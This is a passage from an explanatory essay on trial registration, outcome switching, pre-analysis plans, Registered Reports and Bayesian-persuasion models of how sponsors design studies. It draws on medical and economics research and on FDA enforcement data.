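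The difference remained when they allowed for the sponsor's identity and for features of good design such as blinding, where patients or doctors don't know who is receiving the drug. Careful companies registering earlier than careless ones therefore cannot fully explain it. But a sponsor may still register its more carefully planned trials first, in which case early registration would be more a sign of a reliable trial than a cause of one.

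Readers can use that sign to decide which results to trust, whatever its cause, but regulators need to know the cause to judge whether compulsory registration will improve trials. The test would also miss a sponsor that withheld only its worst results, because those fall far below the threshold and withholding them would not produce a jump.

### When the published outcome is not the registered one

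Registration lets readers check whether an article reports the outcomes that its sponsor promised. Ben Goldacre and colleagues at the University of Oxford did this in a project called COMPare. For six weeks in late 2015, they examined every trial published in five leading medical journals, all of which endorsed guidelines for reporting every planned outcome and explaining any changes. They compared each article with a protocol that predated the trial or, if they could not find one, with the registry entry.

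Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had discrepancies serious enough for the team to write to the journal. On average, the articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and each added about five new outcomes without labelling them as new. The journals published 23 of the 58 letters, with individual journals ranging from none to all of the letters they received.

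Editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, one of the five journals, objected that early registry entries are often vague or out of date, and that COMPare had ignored legitimate later amendments. A change can be legitimate, for example if researchers discover before seeing any results that a measurement is unreliable. But COMPare counted a new outcome against an article only if the article did not declare that it was new, and an author with a good reason for a change can state it in a sentence. The objection weakens the exact percentages more than the conclusion that undeclared changes were common.

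Some discrepancies do not make a drug look better. An article may leave out a secondary outcome because of the journal's length limit, for example. COMPare measured whether articles followed the plan, not whether departures from it favoured the sponsor, so its figure of 87% does not estimate how many trials were reported misleadingly.

The federal rule helps reveal switched outcomes because it requires sponsors to post results for every registered primary and secondary outcome on ClinicalTrials.gov, even if the journal article omits some. Sponsors must also label each outcome as primary, secondary, otherwise planned, or added afterwards. A doctor who reads only the article does not benefit. Registration also does not stop a sponsor from designing a trial to favour its drug, for example by comparing it with a weak alternative.

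### Overdue results and an unused fine

*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due under the 2016 rule. Sponsors had reported 41% of them on time and 64% by the time of the study. Companies were more likely to meet the deadline than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and sponsors that ran many trials were more likely to meet it than those that ran few.

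In April 2026, the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials it considered highly likely to fall under the law had no results on the site. According to King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results*, the agency did not say what period it had examined or how many of the trials involved drugs and how many devices. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* cites an independent tracking tool that puts the missing share at 21.5%. Neither figure directly updates DeVito and colleagues' 36%, because each covers a different set of trials.

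TranspariMED blames part of the uncertainty on the law, which it calls badly written. FDA staff have to go through a trial's files to establish that the law covers it. The agency avoided this work on 30 March 2026 by sending an automated message to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, together responsible for over 3,000 trials. The message asked them to comply voluntarily and was not a formal notice. Some recipients may have submitted results that had not yet completed the quality review.

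The FDA has rarely taken formal action. By April 2026 it had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight notices of noncompliance since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. In late November, Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the agency had sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October.

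There is no public record of the FDA fining a sponsor. In July 2026, the penalties column in its *ClinicalTrials.gov* list of notices was empty, and the Undark article says the agency has never imposed a fine. The FDA has chosen not to do so. When the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned it to impose fines, it refused, citing its discretion, but agreed to make its pre-notices public, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

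The Undark article cites an estimate from the FDAAA Trials Tracker, which DeVito helped to develop, that the FDA could have collected more than $120 billion in fines. But the agency issued eight formal notices in five years, against some 3,000 overdue trials, which suggests that a sponsor with an overdue trial has faced well under a 1% chance of receiving one. Even a sponsor that received a notice could expect time to comply. The FDA's list shows a response letter for six of the eight notices.

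Reminders may still work on sponsors who have simply neglected their duty. Bruckner says messages from European regulators raised reporting rates considerably, and he expects the American ones to bring in hundreds of missing results. Others doubt reminders will be enough. TranspariMED quotes Christopher Morten, the lawyer behind the petition, who worried that the effort might be "more symbolic than substantive", and Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania, who wanted fines. Ignoring a reminder carries no penalty, so reminders are least likely to work on a company with a result it badly wants to hide.

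It is unclear how many sponsors are in that position. Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner at the time, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. TranspariMED thinks deliberate concealment is less of a problem in universities, where researchers gain little professionally from writing up a treatment that failed. Results can also go unreported when researchers change jobs or companies drop products for commercial reasons.

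The reason a result is missing affects what a reader should infer from it. Suppose half of all trials succeed and 30% of results are missing. If sponsors report every success and withhold 60% of the failures, every missing result is a failure. If sponsors are careless and lose 30% of results at random, a missing result is as likely to be a success as a failure. The FDA's 29.6% could reflect either cause or a mixture of the two. Enforcement against careless sponsors would therefore also help to expose dishonest ones, because once the careless sponsors had reported, readers could again assume that the results still missing were failures.

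## Pre-registration and Registered Reports in science

Outside medicine, the law rarely requires researchers to register a study or publish its results. Journals, funders and professional associations have made their own rules. The American Economic Association (AEA) opened a registry for randomised trials in 2013, and its journals require researchers who submit field experiments to register them there. Here the sender is a researcher who wants to publish, and the receivers are editors and readers.

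### Three ways to commit in advance

Suppose an economist wants to know whether free school meals improve attendance. A registry entry might give the start date, the groups of pupils and "school attendance" as the main outcome. The economist could still measure attendance over a month or a year, using school records or parents' answers. A pre-analysis plan would settle those choices and specify the statistical test and how to treat pupils who change schools. Neither document requires anyone to publish the results.

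In a Registered Report, the researcher submits the question, methods and plan before collecting data, so reviewers can ask for changes while there is still time to make them. If the journal accepts the proposal, it also commits to publishing the article whatever the results, provided the researcher carries out the study as agreed.

| | What it fixes before the results | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
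| Registry entry | That the study exists, its treatments and its main outcomes | How to measure and analyse the outcomes |
| Pre-analysis plan | Hypotheses, variables and statistical tests | Whether the results appear |
| Registered Report | The plan and the journal's decision to publish | Analyses that nobody foresaw |

Psychologists usually take "preregistration" to include an analysis plan, but economists do not, and the AEA registry makes a plan optional. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) suspect, in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, that many readers miss this difference and trust any study with a registration number.

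### Opposite conclusions from the same villages

*Reshaping Institutions* (Casey, Glennerster and Miguel, 2012), a study of a development programme in Sierra Leone, shows how much selective reporting a pre-registered plan can rule out. The programme, GoBifo, gave villages grants for local projects and required them to involve women and other marginalised groups in decisions. A lottery determined which villages took part, and the study compared them with the villages that were not selected. It measured more than 300 outcomes, because no single measure shows whether a village's institutions have become more democratic.

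The plan for the GoBifo study grouped outcomes by hypothesis and committed the researchers to reporting the average effect across each group. By that measure, GoBifo improved local public goods and household finances but had no lasting effect on how villages made decisions or who took part in them.

Casey and colleagues then showed what they could have written without the plan. They picked two small sets of statistically significant results, all of them true. One set suggested that GoBifo had weakened local institutions. For example, villages in the programme were less likely to have put a donated tarpaulin to use. The other set suggested that GoBifo had strengthened them, and included a result that these villages were more likely to have taken minutes at their latest community meeting.

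Chance alone can produce enough significant results to argue either that a programme helps or that it does harm. If the programme has no effect on any of 300 outcomes, about 15 will still look significant at the 5% level, and on average half of those will suggest benefit and half harm.

The World Bank evaluated the same programme without registering its study and found more positive effects, according to *A pre-analysis plan example*, teaching material from BITSS, a research-transparency group at Berkeley. BITSS says it is difficult to tell whether selective reporting explains the difference. The two teams may have measured different things.

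### Why a plan can work better than suspicion

*Optimal Pre-analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2024) shows that readers waste evidence if they guard against cherry-picking only by distrusting incomplete reports, without asking for a plan. In the paper's model, an analyst reports hard evidence to a decision-maker who does not know which results the analyst has.

Their example is an experiment at two sites, each of which may fail to produce any data. The first site has a 90% chance of producing an estimate and the second has a 50% chance. Both estimate the same effect, with independent errors with a standard deviation of one. The analyst always wants the decision-maker to conclude that the effect is positive. The decision-maker wants to reach that conclusion wrongly at most 5% of the time.

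If the decision-maker takes reports at face value, an analyst with both estimates can submit the first, the second or the two combined, whichever passes the test. When there is no effect, at least one of the three passes about 11% of the time. The decision-maker could prevent this by requiring both estimates, but would then learn nothing whenever either site failed to produce one. Relying on the first site alone, and counting a missing estimate as a failed test, loses less.

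A plan does better because the analyst often knows in advance which sites are likely to work. Suppose the analyst knows this for certain. An analyst who expects data from both sites will register the combined test, and one who expects data from a single site will register a test of that site. Working out the probabilities for each rule gives:

| Decision-maker's rule | False positives when there is no effect | Chance of detecting an effect of 2 |
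|---|---|---|
| Accept whatever the analyst reports | 7.5% | 73% |
| Require both estimates | 2.3% | 40% |
| Use only the first site | 4.5% | 57% |
| Apply the test in the analyst's plan | 4.8% | 72% |

The plan detects nearly as many real effects as the credulous rule while keeping false positives below 5%. The analyst has to choose the test before seeing the data. Otherwise, an analyst with a good result from one site and a bad one from the other could claim that the second site had produced nothing.

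Kasy and Spiess prove that the best rule for testing a hypothesis generally lets the analyst choose any valid test that uses all the results that might become available. The decision-maker then applies that test and assumes the worst about any result the analyst does not report. This builds the suspicion behind the unraveling argument into the rule, so the rule does not depend on each reader being sophisticated. But somebody has to compare the report with the plan and penalise missing results.

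### Late and vague entries

In practice, many economists have registered too late or too vaguely for anyone to make that comparison. Abrams, Libgober and List (2020) estimated in *Research Registries* that more than 90% of randomised trials in economics were not registered at all. That figure comes from working papers in experimental economics, many of which report laboratory experiments that economists were not then expected to register. Authors had registered about half of the trials published in leading journals between 2017 and mid-2019.

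Abrams and colleagues found that only half of the trials in the AEA registry were registered before treatment began. They read 300 entries that researchers had filed in time, and found that even the most detailed outcomes left room for choice. A typical specific entry listed the number of fruits each person ate, without saying which fruits or when. Among the 119 of these trials for which they found working papers, the researchers had changed how they constructed a main outcome in 10% and had added a main outcome in 25%.

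Registration has spread since then. *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics* (Imai, Toussaert and colleagues, 2025) reports a search of 19 leading journals that found seven articles with a registered experiment in 2017 and more than 170 in 2023. In a survey of 519 researchers for the same paper, 86% had registered at least one study.

Leight, Asri and Imai (2024), in *Pathways from Registration to Publication*, traced the trials that researchers entered in the AEA registry between 2013 and 2016. About 22% of those published in journals were registered only after publication. Economics journals do not require earlier registration, whereas the medical editors' 2005 rule made sponsors register before they knew which trials would succeed.

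Abrams and colleagues use a model to argue that banning late entries could increase registration rather than reduce it. Suppose a researcher loses 1 point in time and trouble by registering, and a success is worth 3 points more to the researcher if it is registered. A failure is worth nothing either way. Of 100 researchers, 60 have a 50% chance of success and 40 have a 20% chance.

If the registry accepts late entries and readers ignore the dates, everyone waits for the results and registers only the successes, an average of 38. If the registry bans late entries, the 60 more confident researchers all register, because they expect to gain 1.5, which is more than the cost. The other 40 don't, because they expect to gain only 0.6, which is less than the cost. Registrations rise from 38 to 60 and include about 30 failures. An early entry also shows readers that the researcher was confident.

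The result depends on how many researchers are confident. With 20 confident researchers and 80 doubtful ones, the same ban would reduce registrations from 26 to 20. Abrams and colleagues adjusted their own model to match the pattern of entries in the AEA registry, and found that a ban increased registration under several sets of assumptions. They also warn that if journals required early registration for publication, some researchers would not run their experiments. They suggest requiring researchers who register early to upload the documents they have already written for their ethics board, which would make entries more specific with little extra work.

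### What a plan adds to an entry

To test whether registration works, Brodeur and colleagues collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. Researchers had registered 83 of the trials before they ended, 44 with a plan and 39 without.

Brodeur and colleagues looked for a suspicious surplus of results just above the threshold for significance, as Decker and Ottaviani did for drug trials. They also used several other methods, since none can identify p-hacking with certainty. Registered trials as a group looked no better than unregistered ones at the 5% and 10% thresholds, but registered trials with a pre-analysis plan showed less p-hacking and less publication bias around the 5% threshold.

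Unlike Brodeur and colleagues, Decker and Ottaviani found that advance registration was associated with cleaner results in drug trials. The difference may be due to what an entry has to contain, because Abrams and colleagues found that early entries on ClinicalTrials.gov were somewhat more specific than those in the AEA registry. Decker and Ottaviani also define advance registration differently from Brodeur and colleagues, who could count a trial as registered even if it entered the registry after most of its data had been collected.

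The comparison also does not prove that plans prevent p-hacking, because careful researchers may be more likely to write one. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the benefit might disappear if journals required plans, since researchers who now write none could comply by writing a vague one. They also found relatively little p-hacking in these trials overall. They call their study exploratory because they cannot prove that they posted its plan before starting the analysis.

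Researchers do not always follow their plans, either. Ofosu and Posner (2023), in *Pre-Analysis Plans*, examined 195 plans that economists and political scientists had registered between 2011 and 2016, of which 93 had led to a publicly available paper. Only about 61% of those papers reported results for every main hypothesis in the plan. About 18% tested hypotheses that were not in the plan, and most of these did not say so.

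Reviewers could catch such omissions. In the survey by Imai and colleagues, 70% of researchers said they look at registration documents at least some of the time when reviewing an article. But respondents disagreed about whose job it is to check, so an author cannot be sure anyone will check.

### Registered hypotheses that never get an answer

A registry lets researchers count missing results as well as missing studies, and the two counts differ greatly. Of the 898 field trials that Leight and colleagues traced, 535 had led to a journal article and 240 to a working paper or other document. Only 123 (14%) had produced nothing the team could find.

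In the conference presentation *Beyond Publication Bias*, Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2026) instead counted individual hypotheses. They derived 5,048 hypotheses from the AEA registry entries for 317 trials and searched for a result for each one. Eight or nine years after registration, the average trial had no available result for 58% of its hypotheses. Trials with a plan did only slightly better than the rest. Most of the missing results therefore belong to studies that did produce a paper.

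Part of this underreporting occurs because hypotheses multiply. An economist who registers three treatments and five outcomes has committed to reporting 15 results, perhaps without noticing. In trials with more than ten hypotheses, researchers reported 32% of them on average. The team also had to interpret vague entries, although authors who checked the team's wording agreed with it 82% of the time.

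On average, 64% of the reported results were null, meaning that they were not significant at the 5% level. Readers may not notice this, because 71% of the papers in Leight and colleagues' sample mentioned no null result in the abstract. Leight and colleagues also found that trials with more null results in the abstract were less likely to appear in the five most prestigious journals. A paper that reports every result in an appendix can still give a selective account in its abstract.

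Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues ran an experiment on the authors to find out why results were missing. One group received an email with a blank form for reporting results. A second received a form the team had already filled in with any results it had found, and a third was also offered 30 hours of research assistance or $1,500. A control group received nothing.

The blank form had almost no effect on the share of hypotheses with results. The completed form raised that share by about six percentage points, with or without the offer of help, and none of the authors took the money. The completed form also raised the share of hypotheses with an explanation for missing results by nine points, typically that the treatment never took place or that no data existed.

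These replies suggest that a missing result is weaker evidence of a null finding here than it was in the antidepressant trials, where nearly all the unpublished trials were negative or questionable. Of the results that authors added, 68% were null, close to the share among those already available, so assuming that every missing result was null would have been too pessimistic. But the additions came from only 27 studies, and more than half of them were already buried in a published document. Authors with something to hide could also have ignored the email.

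### Accepting articles before the results exist

Registered Reports should reduce selective reporting, because a researcher who has already been promised publication gains little from a significant result. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 randomly chosen ordinary articles. They found that 96% of the ordinary articles reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the Registered Reports.

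The lower figure is easier to believe. If half of all tested hypotheses are true, studies detect 80% of the true ones, and 5% of the false ones produce positive results by chance, then 42.5% of results will be positive. To reach 96% honestly, psychologists would have to test almost only true hypotheses and detect almost all of them.

Scheel and colleagues could not attribute the whole gap to the Registered Report format. More than half of the Registered Reports repeated earlier studies, often because someone doubted the original findings. But even among those that tested new ideas, only about half of the results were positive. Researchers may also choose a Registered Report when they expect a null result that would otherwise be hard to publish.

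Evidence in favour of these reforms can itself be selectively reported. In *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, Protzko and colleagues (2023) reported that four laboratories succeeded in 86% of attempts to replicate 16 new findings, and credited practices including preregistration and large samples. The journal retracted the article in 2024. Its editors concluded that the authors had not preregistered the analysis behind the main claim, although the article said they had, and that they had chosen measures and analyses after seeing the data. The authors accepted that the statements about preregistration were wrong but disputed the other criticisms.

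Comparing the article with the project's archived plans helped critics expose the error, but only after the article had passed peer review.

*Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* argues that publishing regardless of the results uses some of readers' limited attention on findings that change nobody's decisions. In the paper's model, the best policy allows a little manipulation. The journal raises the bar above which it always publishes, and publishes results just below that bar with some probability, which weakens the incentive to exaggerate. The paper also finds that a journal should not insist on registered experiments when they are very expensive, because researchers would run too few of them. Cheaper studies that leave more room for manipulation can then be worth publishing.

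### Is open data enough?

Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, argues that readers need good reasons for the analysis, access to the data and code, and checks on whether other reasonable analyses give the same answer. They do not need to know what the researcher originally planned. On this view, if a researcher planned one test and then used another, the switch matters only if the second test was a poor choice.

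In one of Rubin's examples, a researcher tests 20 colours of jelly bean for a link with acne, finds one only for green, and claims that jelly beans cause acne. If there is no real link, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent tests will be significant at the 5% level. Rubin argues that a reader with access to the data would see the other 19 colours and question the claim.

Open data works well against p-hacking on a shared dataset. If there are five defensible ways to score the data, a reader can try all five. It works less well when the missing tests were separate experiments, because a researcher can share the data from one experiment without mentioning the other four. Rubin acknowledges that a researcher could remove the other colours from the materials. A dated plan helps because it gives readers some indication of what the shared file should contain.

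Rubin also argues that a hypothesis from earlier literature remains a genuine prediction even if the researcher found it only after seeing the results. That is reasonable if the researcher looked up a single hypothesis. But a researcher who searches 20 published hypotheses for one that fits the data has the same 64% chance of a false success as the jelly bean researcher. Rubin thinks readers can recognise a strained rationale without seeing a pre-registered plan, but the literature may well contain good rationales for several of the 20.

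### Surprises that a plan did not foresee

Olken (2015), in *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans*, raises a more practical objection. Later analyses often depend on earlier results, so a complete plan has to cover every combination of results, and ten yes-or-no questions that each affect the next step produce 1,024 combinations. Olken worries that researchers who had to specify everything would write simpler papers and lose some nuance. He still sees advantages in fixing one or a few main outcomes, and the methods for analysing them, in advance. A plan can also protect researchers from a sponsor who wants a favourable answer.

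Many of the economists Imai and colleagues surveyed shared the worry about exploration, expecting registration to reduce creativity and the amount of research. Fewer than a quarter of respondents wanted their professional association to make it compulsory. Most, however, thought that researchers should be free to depart from a plan if they document and explain the changes. Imai and colleagues do this themselves by labelling each unplanned test as exploratory.

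Readers who see an analysis labeled as unplanned know to be careful, but not how much to discount the result. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* proposes a way to calculate the discount. The researcher states which results would have led them to include the unplanned analysis in the paper, then corrects the estimate to account for that selection.

Suppose a researcher would have reported an unplanned estimate only if it was more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. If the estimate is 2.5 standard errors above zero, the corrected figure is about 1.5, because many smaller effects would have been reported only if chance had inflated their estimates. If the estimate is 4, the correction is negligible. No correction is needed if the researcher ran the new analysis for a reason unrelated to the data, such as the invention of a better statistical method.

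The paper applies its method to an experiment on sleep among poor workers in India. The researchers had planned to measure net savings, but participants withdrew large sums just before the study ended, so they emphasised deposits instead. The paper constructs three plausible conditions for departing from the plan, and the correction ranges from zero to an economically meaningful change depending on which one applies.

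The method still gives valid but less precise answers if the researcher can describe only the part of the condition close to the actual results. But it is designed for honest researchers. A researcher who tried 20 unplanned analyses and described the condition for only the best one would get too small a correction, and a reader without a record of the other 19 could not tell.

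## What registration leaves to the sender: the choice of question and design

Even if senders registered every investigation, followed their plans and published the results, they would still decide what to investigate and how. A registry makes that decision public and binding, but does not ensure that it serves the receiver. The theory of Bayesian persuasion studies this situation, in which a sender openly chooses an investigation and has to report whatever it finds, and the receiver understands why the sender chose it.

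### A prosecutor who reports everything

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, give the example of a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides whom to question and which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report the full outcome. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%.

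Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor gets more convictions from a less accurate investigation. Out of 100 defendants, it flags all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and clears the other 40. A flagged defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts all 60.

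The judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but she still cannot do better with the evidence she has. The prosecutor cannot get more than 60 convictions, because at least half of the people convicted must be guilty and only 30 defendants are. The judge is right 70% of the time with or without the investigation, because without it she wrongly acquits 30 guilty people and with it she wrongly convicts 30 innocent ones.

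Kamenica and Gentzkow cite trial registration as an especially clear case of the commitment their model assumes, since a sponsor has to register the design before enrolling patients. They also show that letting the prosecutor conceal the result would not change the outcome, as long as the judge knows which investigation he chose. She would treat silence as a bad result, as in the unraveling argument.

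### When registration helps the sender

Now suppose the prosecutor can secretly retest anyone who tests negative, and show the judge only positive results. If the errors are independent, the second test flags another 17 innocent people. A defendant with a positive result is then guilty with probability 39%, so a judge who expects the retesting will acquit everyone.

| Out of 100 defendants | Convicted | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
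|---|---|---|---|
| No investigation | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Registered test of the prosecutor's choice | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Secret second test, sophisticated judge | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Secret second test, naive judge | 77 | 47 | 53 |
| Test that always reveals the truth | 30 | 0 | 100 |

With a sophisticated judge, the prosecutor gets all the benefit of registration, with 60 convictions instead of none. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication with a rational receiver can give the sender a larger gain. With a naive judge, registration protects defendants, so the prosecutor would prefer secrecy. Whether a company favours a registry may therefore depend on how sceptical it expects its audience to be.

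The judge can believe the prosecutor even if the prosecutor doesn't register every test. If the first test is public and clears the defendant, the defendant is certainly innocent, and no later test can change that. If it flags the defendant, the judge will convict anyway. The prosecutor therefore has no reason to run more tests, and the judge need not worry about hidden ones. Dai and colleagues show that the prosecutor in this example can do as well as with a binding promise to stop testing, however uncertain the judge is about how many more tests the prosecutor could run.

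That changes if more evidence could bring a longer sentence. Suppose the judge convicts when the probability of guilt reaches one third and gives a long sentence when it reaches two thirds, with the same payoffs as in the earlier three-action example from Dai and colleagues. The prosecutor's best public test now flags 90 defendants, of whom 30 are guilty, but he would be tempted to search in secret for conclusive proof against everyone it flags. Even a 50% chance that he can run one more experiment leaves him worse off than a binding promise would, so he would want a registry that covered every later test as well as the first.

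### Comparators and margins in drug trials

Drug companies make similar choices when they design trials. Suppose one existing drug cures 70% of patients, another cures 55%, and a company's new drug cures 65%. If the company compares its drug with the weaker one, a trial with 500 patients in each group has about a 90% chance of showing that the new drug is better. The company can register this trial and report it in full, but a doctor choosing between the new drug and the best existing one will learn little from it.

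The company could instead compare its drug with the best one but set an easier test. A non-inferiority trial checks whether a new treatment is worse than an existing one by more than a margin fixed in advance. This can be sensible if the new treatment is cheaper or has fewer side effects. But with 2,000 patients in each group, the usual 95% confidence interval and a margin of ten percentage points, the drug that cures 65% has a 92% chance of passing as non-inferior to the one that cures 70%. With a margin of five points, its chance is 2.5%.

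Companies sponsored 171 of the 232 non-inferiority drug trials reviewed in *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials* (2010). *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials* (2024) examined 88 trials, mostly of devices. Companies sponsored about 80% of them, and 82% of the 88 claimed success. A high success rate does not by itself show that the margins were too generous, because companies may test only treatments they have good reason to expect will pass.

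Gyawali, Tessema and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Justification, Funding, Success, and Survival Outcomes of Randomized Noninferiority Trials*, compared cancer drug trials by funding source. Industry-funded trials were less likely to justify using a non-inferiority design, but funding was not associated with success. The comparison included only 23 trials, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

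The evidence that sponsors' trials tend to favour sponsors' products is stronger, but it does not show that design is the reason. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* (2022) found a positive primary outcome in 85% of industry-funded trials and 67% of the others. Among trials that compared the product with another active treatment, the figures were 85% and 71%, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 37 of the 157 trials had no declared industry funding, so the comparison group was small.

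*Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (2007) offers some evidence against another possible explanation, that companies simply have better products to test. It examined trials that compared statins, which lower cholesterol, with each other or with different drugs. The sponsor was the main factor associated with which drug came out ahead, even among industry-funded trials. If each company's trials favour its own statin, the quality of the drugs cannot be the whole explanation.

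The statin review covered only published trials, so companies may have produced the pattern by hiding trials that went badly. Registration and compulsory reporting of results would reduce any bias from hidden trials, but not the bias that comes from choosing a favourable dose, comparator or margin.

### Which facts the data can reveal

A sender can also influence a decision by choosing which facts a dataset can establish. *Identification Design* illustrates this with an observational study, in which doctors rather than a lottery decide who gets a treatment. Translated into 1,000 patients, half of them with a mild form of a disease and half with a severe form, its figures are:

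| | Untreated | Recovered | Treated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 50 | 400 | 100 |
| Severe | 400 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| All patients | 500 | 50 | 500 | 100 |

Suppose a treatment halves the recovery rate of mild patients, from 50% to 25%, and has no effect on severe ones. Overall, 25% of patients would recover if nobody received it and 12.5% if everybody did. But a researcher who leaves out severity can truthfully report that 20% of treated patients recovered and only 10% of untreated ones.

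The policymaker, who judges each policy by its worst case, knows that a hidden factor may have influenced who got the treatment. If he treats everyone, the worst case is that none of the currently untreated patients benefit, and 100 in 1,000 recover. If he treats no one, the worst case is that none of the currently treated patients recover without treatment, and 50 in 1,000 recover overall. He therefore treats everyone, which is the wrong policy.

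The paper proves that a researcher can steer such a policymaker in every treatment study of this kind. In most cases the researcher can reveal exactly how well the preferred treatment works and leave doubt only about the alternatives. But the result depends on the policymaker's pessimism. A policymaker who knew that doctors usually treat the mild cases first would discount the 20% and might reach the right decision.

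A pre-analysis plan helps if it commits the researcher to report results by severity. *Identification Design* cites a study by Lenz and Sahn (2021) that shows why such commitments matter. In over 30% of the observational articles they sampled from a leading political science journal, the result was significant only because the researchers had added control variables, and the articles neither disclosed nor justified this effect. But a plan does not help if the study never records severity. Assigning patients by lottery would solve the problem in this example, because the treated and untreated groups would contain similar shares of mild cases.

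### Why a receiver may want part of the design hidden

*False Positives and Transparency* (Libgober, 2022) shows that a receiver can be better off not seeing some features of a study's design, even ones that contribute to bias. If the receiver suspects bias in a hidden feature, the sender may compensate by improving a visible one.

For example, suppose half of all products are good and good products always pass a trial. Buyers can see how large the trial is. The company can also select patients in a way that makes a bad product more likely to pass:

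| Chance that a bad product passes | Fair selection | Favourable selection |
|---|---|---|
| Small trial | 20% | 60% |
| Large trial | 5% | 15% |

Buyers buy the product only if they are at least 70% sure that it is good. If they can see how the company selected patients, the company runs a small, fair trial, because a pass raises their belief to 83% and a large trial costs more. If they cannot see the selection, they assume it was favourable. A pass in a small trial then raises their belief to only 63%, so the company has to run a large one, where a pass raises it to 87%. Although the company does select patients favourably, only 15% of bad products pass the large trial, compared with 20% in the small, fair one.

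Secrecy helps these buyers only if the company can afford the large trial. If the trial would cost more than the sales are worth, the company runs no trial, and buyers would have been better off seeing the whole design.

Shishkin (2023), in *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure*, finds that making designs public can also lead senders to choose easier tests. In his model, a test sometimes produces no usable result, so a sender with a bad result can claim to have none. If usable results are rare enough, the sender chooses a simple pass/fail test, and sets a lower pass mark when the receiver can see the design than when it is secret. A lower pass mark means fewer failures, which makes silence less suspicious. If usable results are common, making the design public has no effect. A registry that publishes designs but does not enforce the reporting of results could therefore make tests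 easier.

### Letting the receiver set the test

A more direct remedy is to let the receiver choose the investigation. The judge would order the one that always reveals the truth, and a drug regulator could specify the comparator and the margin. More modestly, Gyawali and colleagues recommend that regulators look harder at the reasons for using a non-inferiority design. A regulator that prescribes the whole trial needs to know which designs are feasible and informative, and the company often knows more about that.

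A receiver who cannot design the test can still demand stronger evidence. Suppose the judge commits to convicting only if the probability of guilt is at least 90%. The prosecutor's best investigation now flags the 30 guilty defendants and about three innocent ones, so the judge is right in about 97 cases out of 100, up from 70. The commitment has to be binding, because the judge would still rather convict a defendant who is 60% likely to be guilty. If the prosecutor expects her to do so, he will go back to the weaker investigation.

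### Thresholds based on cost and profit

A regulator can also set its standard of evidence so that companies can't expect to profit from testing products they know to be worthless. Suppose a trial costs 10 and approval is worth 200. If a worthless product has a 5% chance of passing, a company that tests it expects to gain 0.05 × 200 = 10, which only covers the cost. Any higher chance would make testing profitable on average, so the highest false-positive rate that removes the incentive is the cost of the trial divided by the value of approval. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, credit Tetenov (2016) with introducing this approach and the cost-to-profit limit on false positives.

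A single approval threshold gives companies very different incentives depending on how much approval is worth. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, consider a trial that costs $10 million and leads to approval for 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it gains $40 million on average. If ineffective drugs outnumbered effective ones by 20 to one and all companies ran trials, 56% of approved drugs would be ineffective.

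Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.5% would deter the company with the billion-dollar market, but it would also block some good drugs. With a standard one-sided test and the same number of patients, the share of effective drugs that pass would fall from 80% to about 46%. Restoring it to 80% would take nearly twice as many patients. If the trial's cost rose in proportion, to about $19 million, the regulator could then allow a false-positive rate of 1.9% and still deter trials of worthless drugs.

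Most companies are not certain whether their drug works, but Shi and colleagues point out that the decision to run a trial reveals something about how confident a company is. If a trial costs 10 and approval is worth 200, a company that cares only about average profit will run the trial only if the chance of approval is at least 5%. If the false-positive rate is 1%, at most one percentage point of that chance can come from an ineffective drug passing by luck. So at most a fifth of approved drugs will be ineffective, even if the regulator knows nothing about the drugs companies are developing. If the false-positive rate is 5%, the whole 5% could come from luck, so the same reasoning gives no protection. Companies that dislike risk will need better odds before they run a trial, which screens out more ineffective drugs but also some effective ones.

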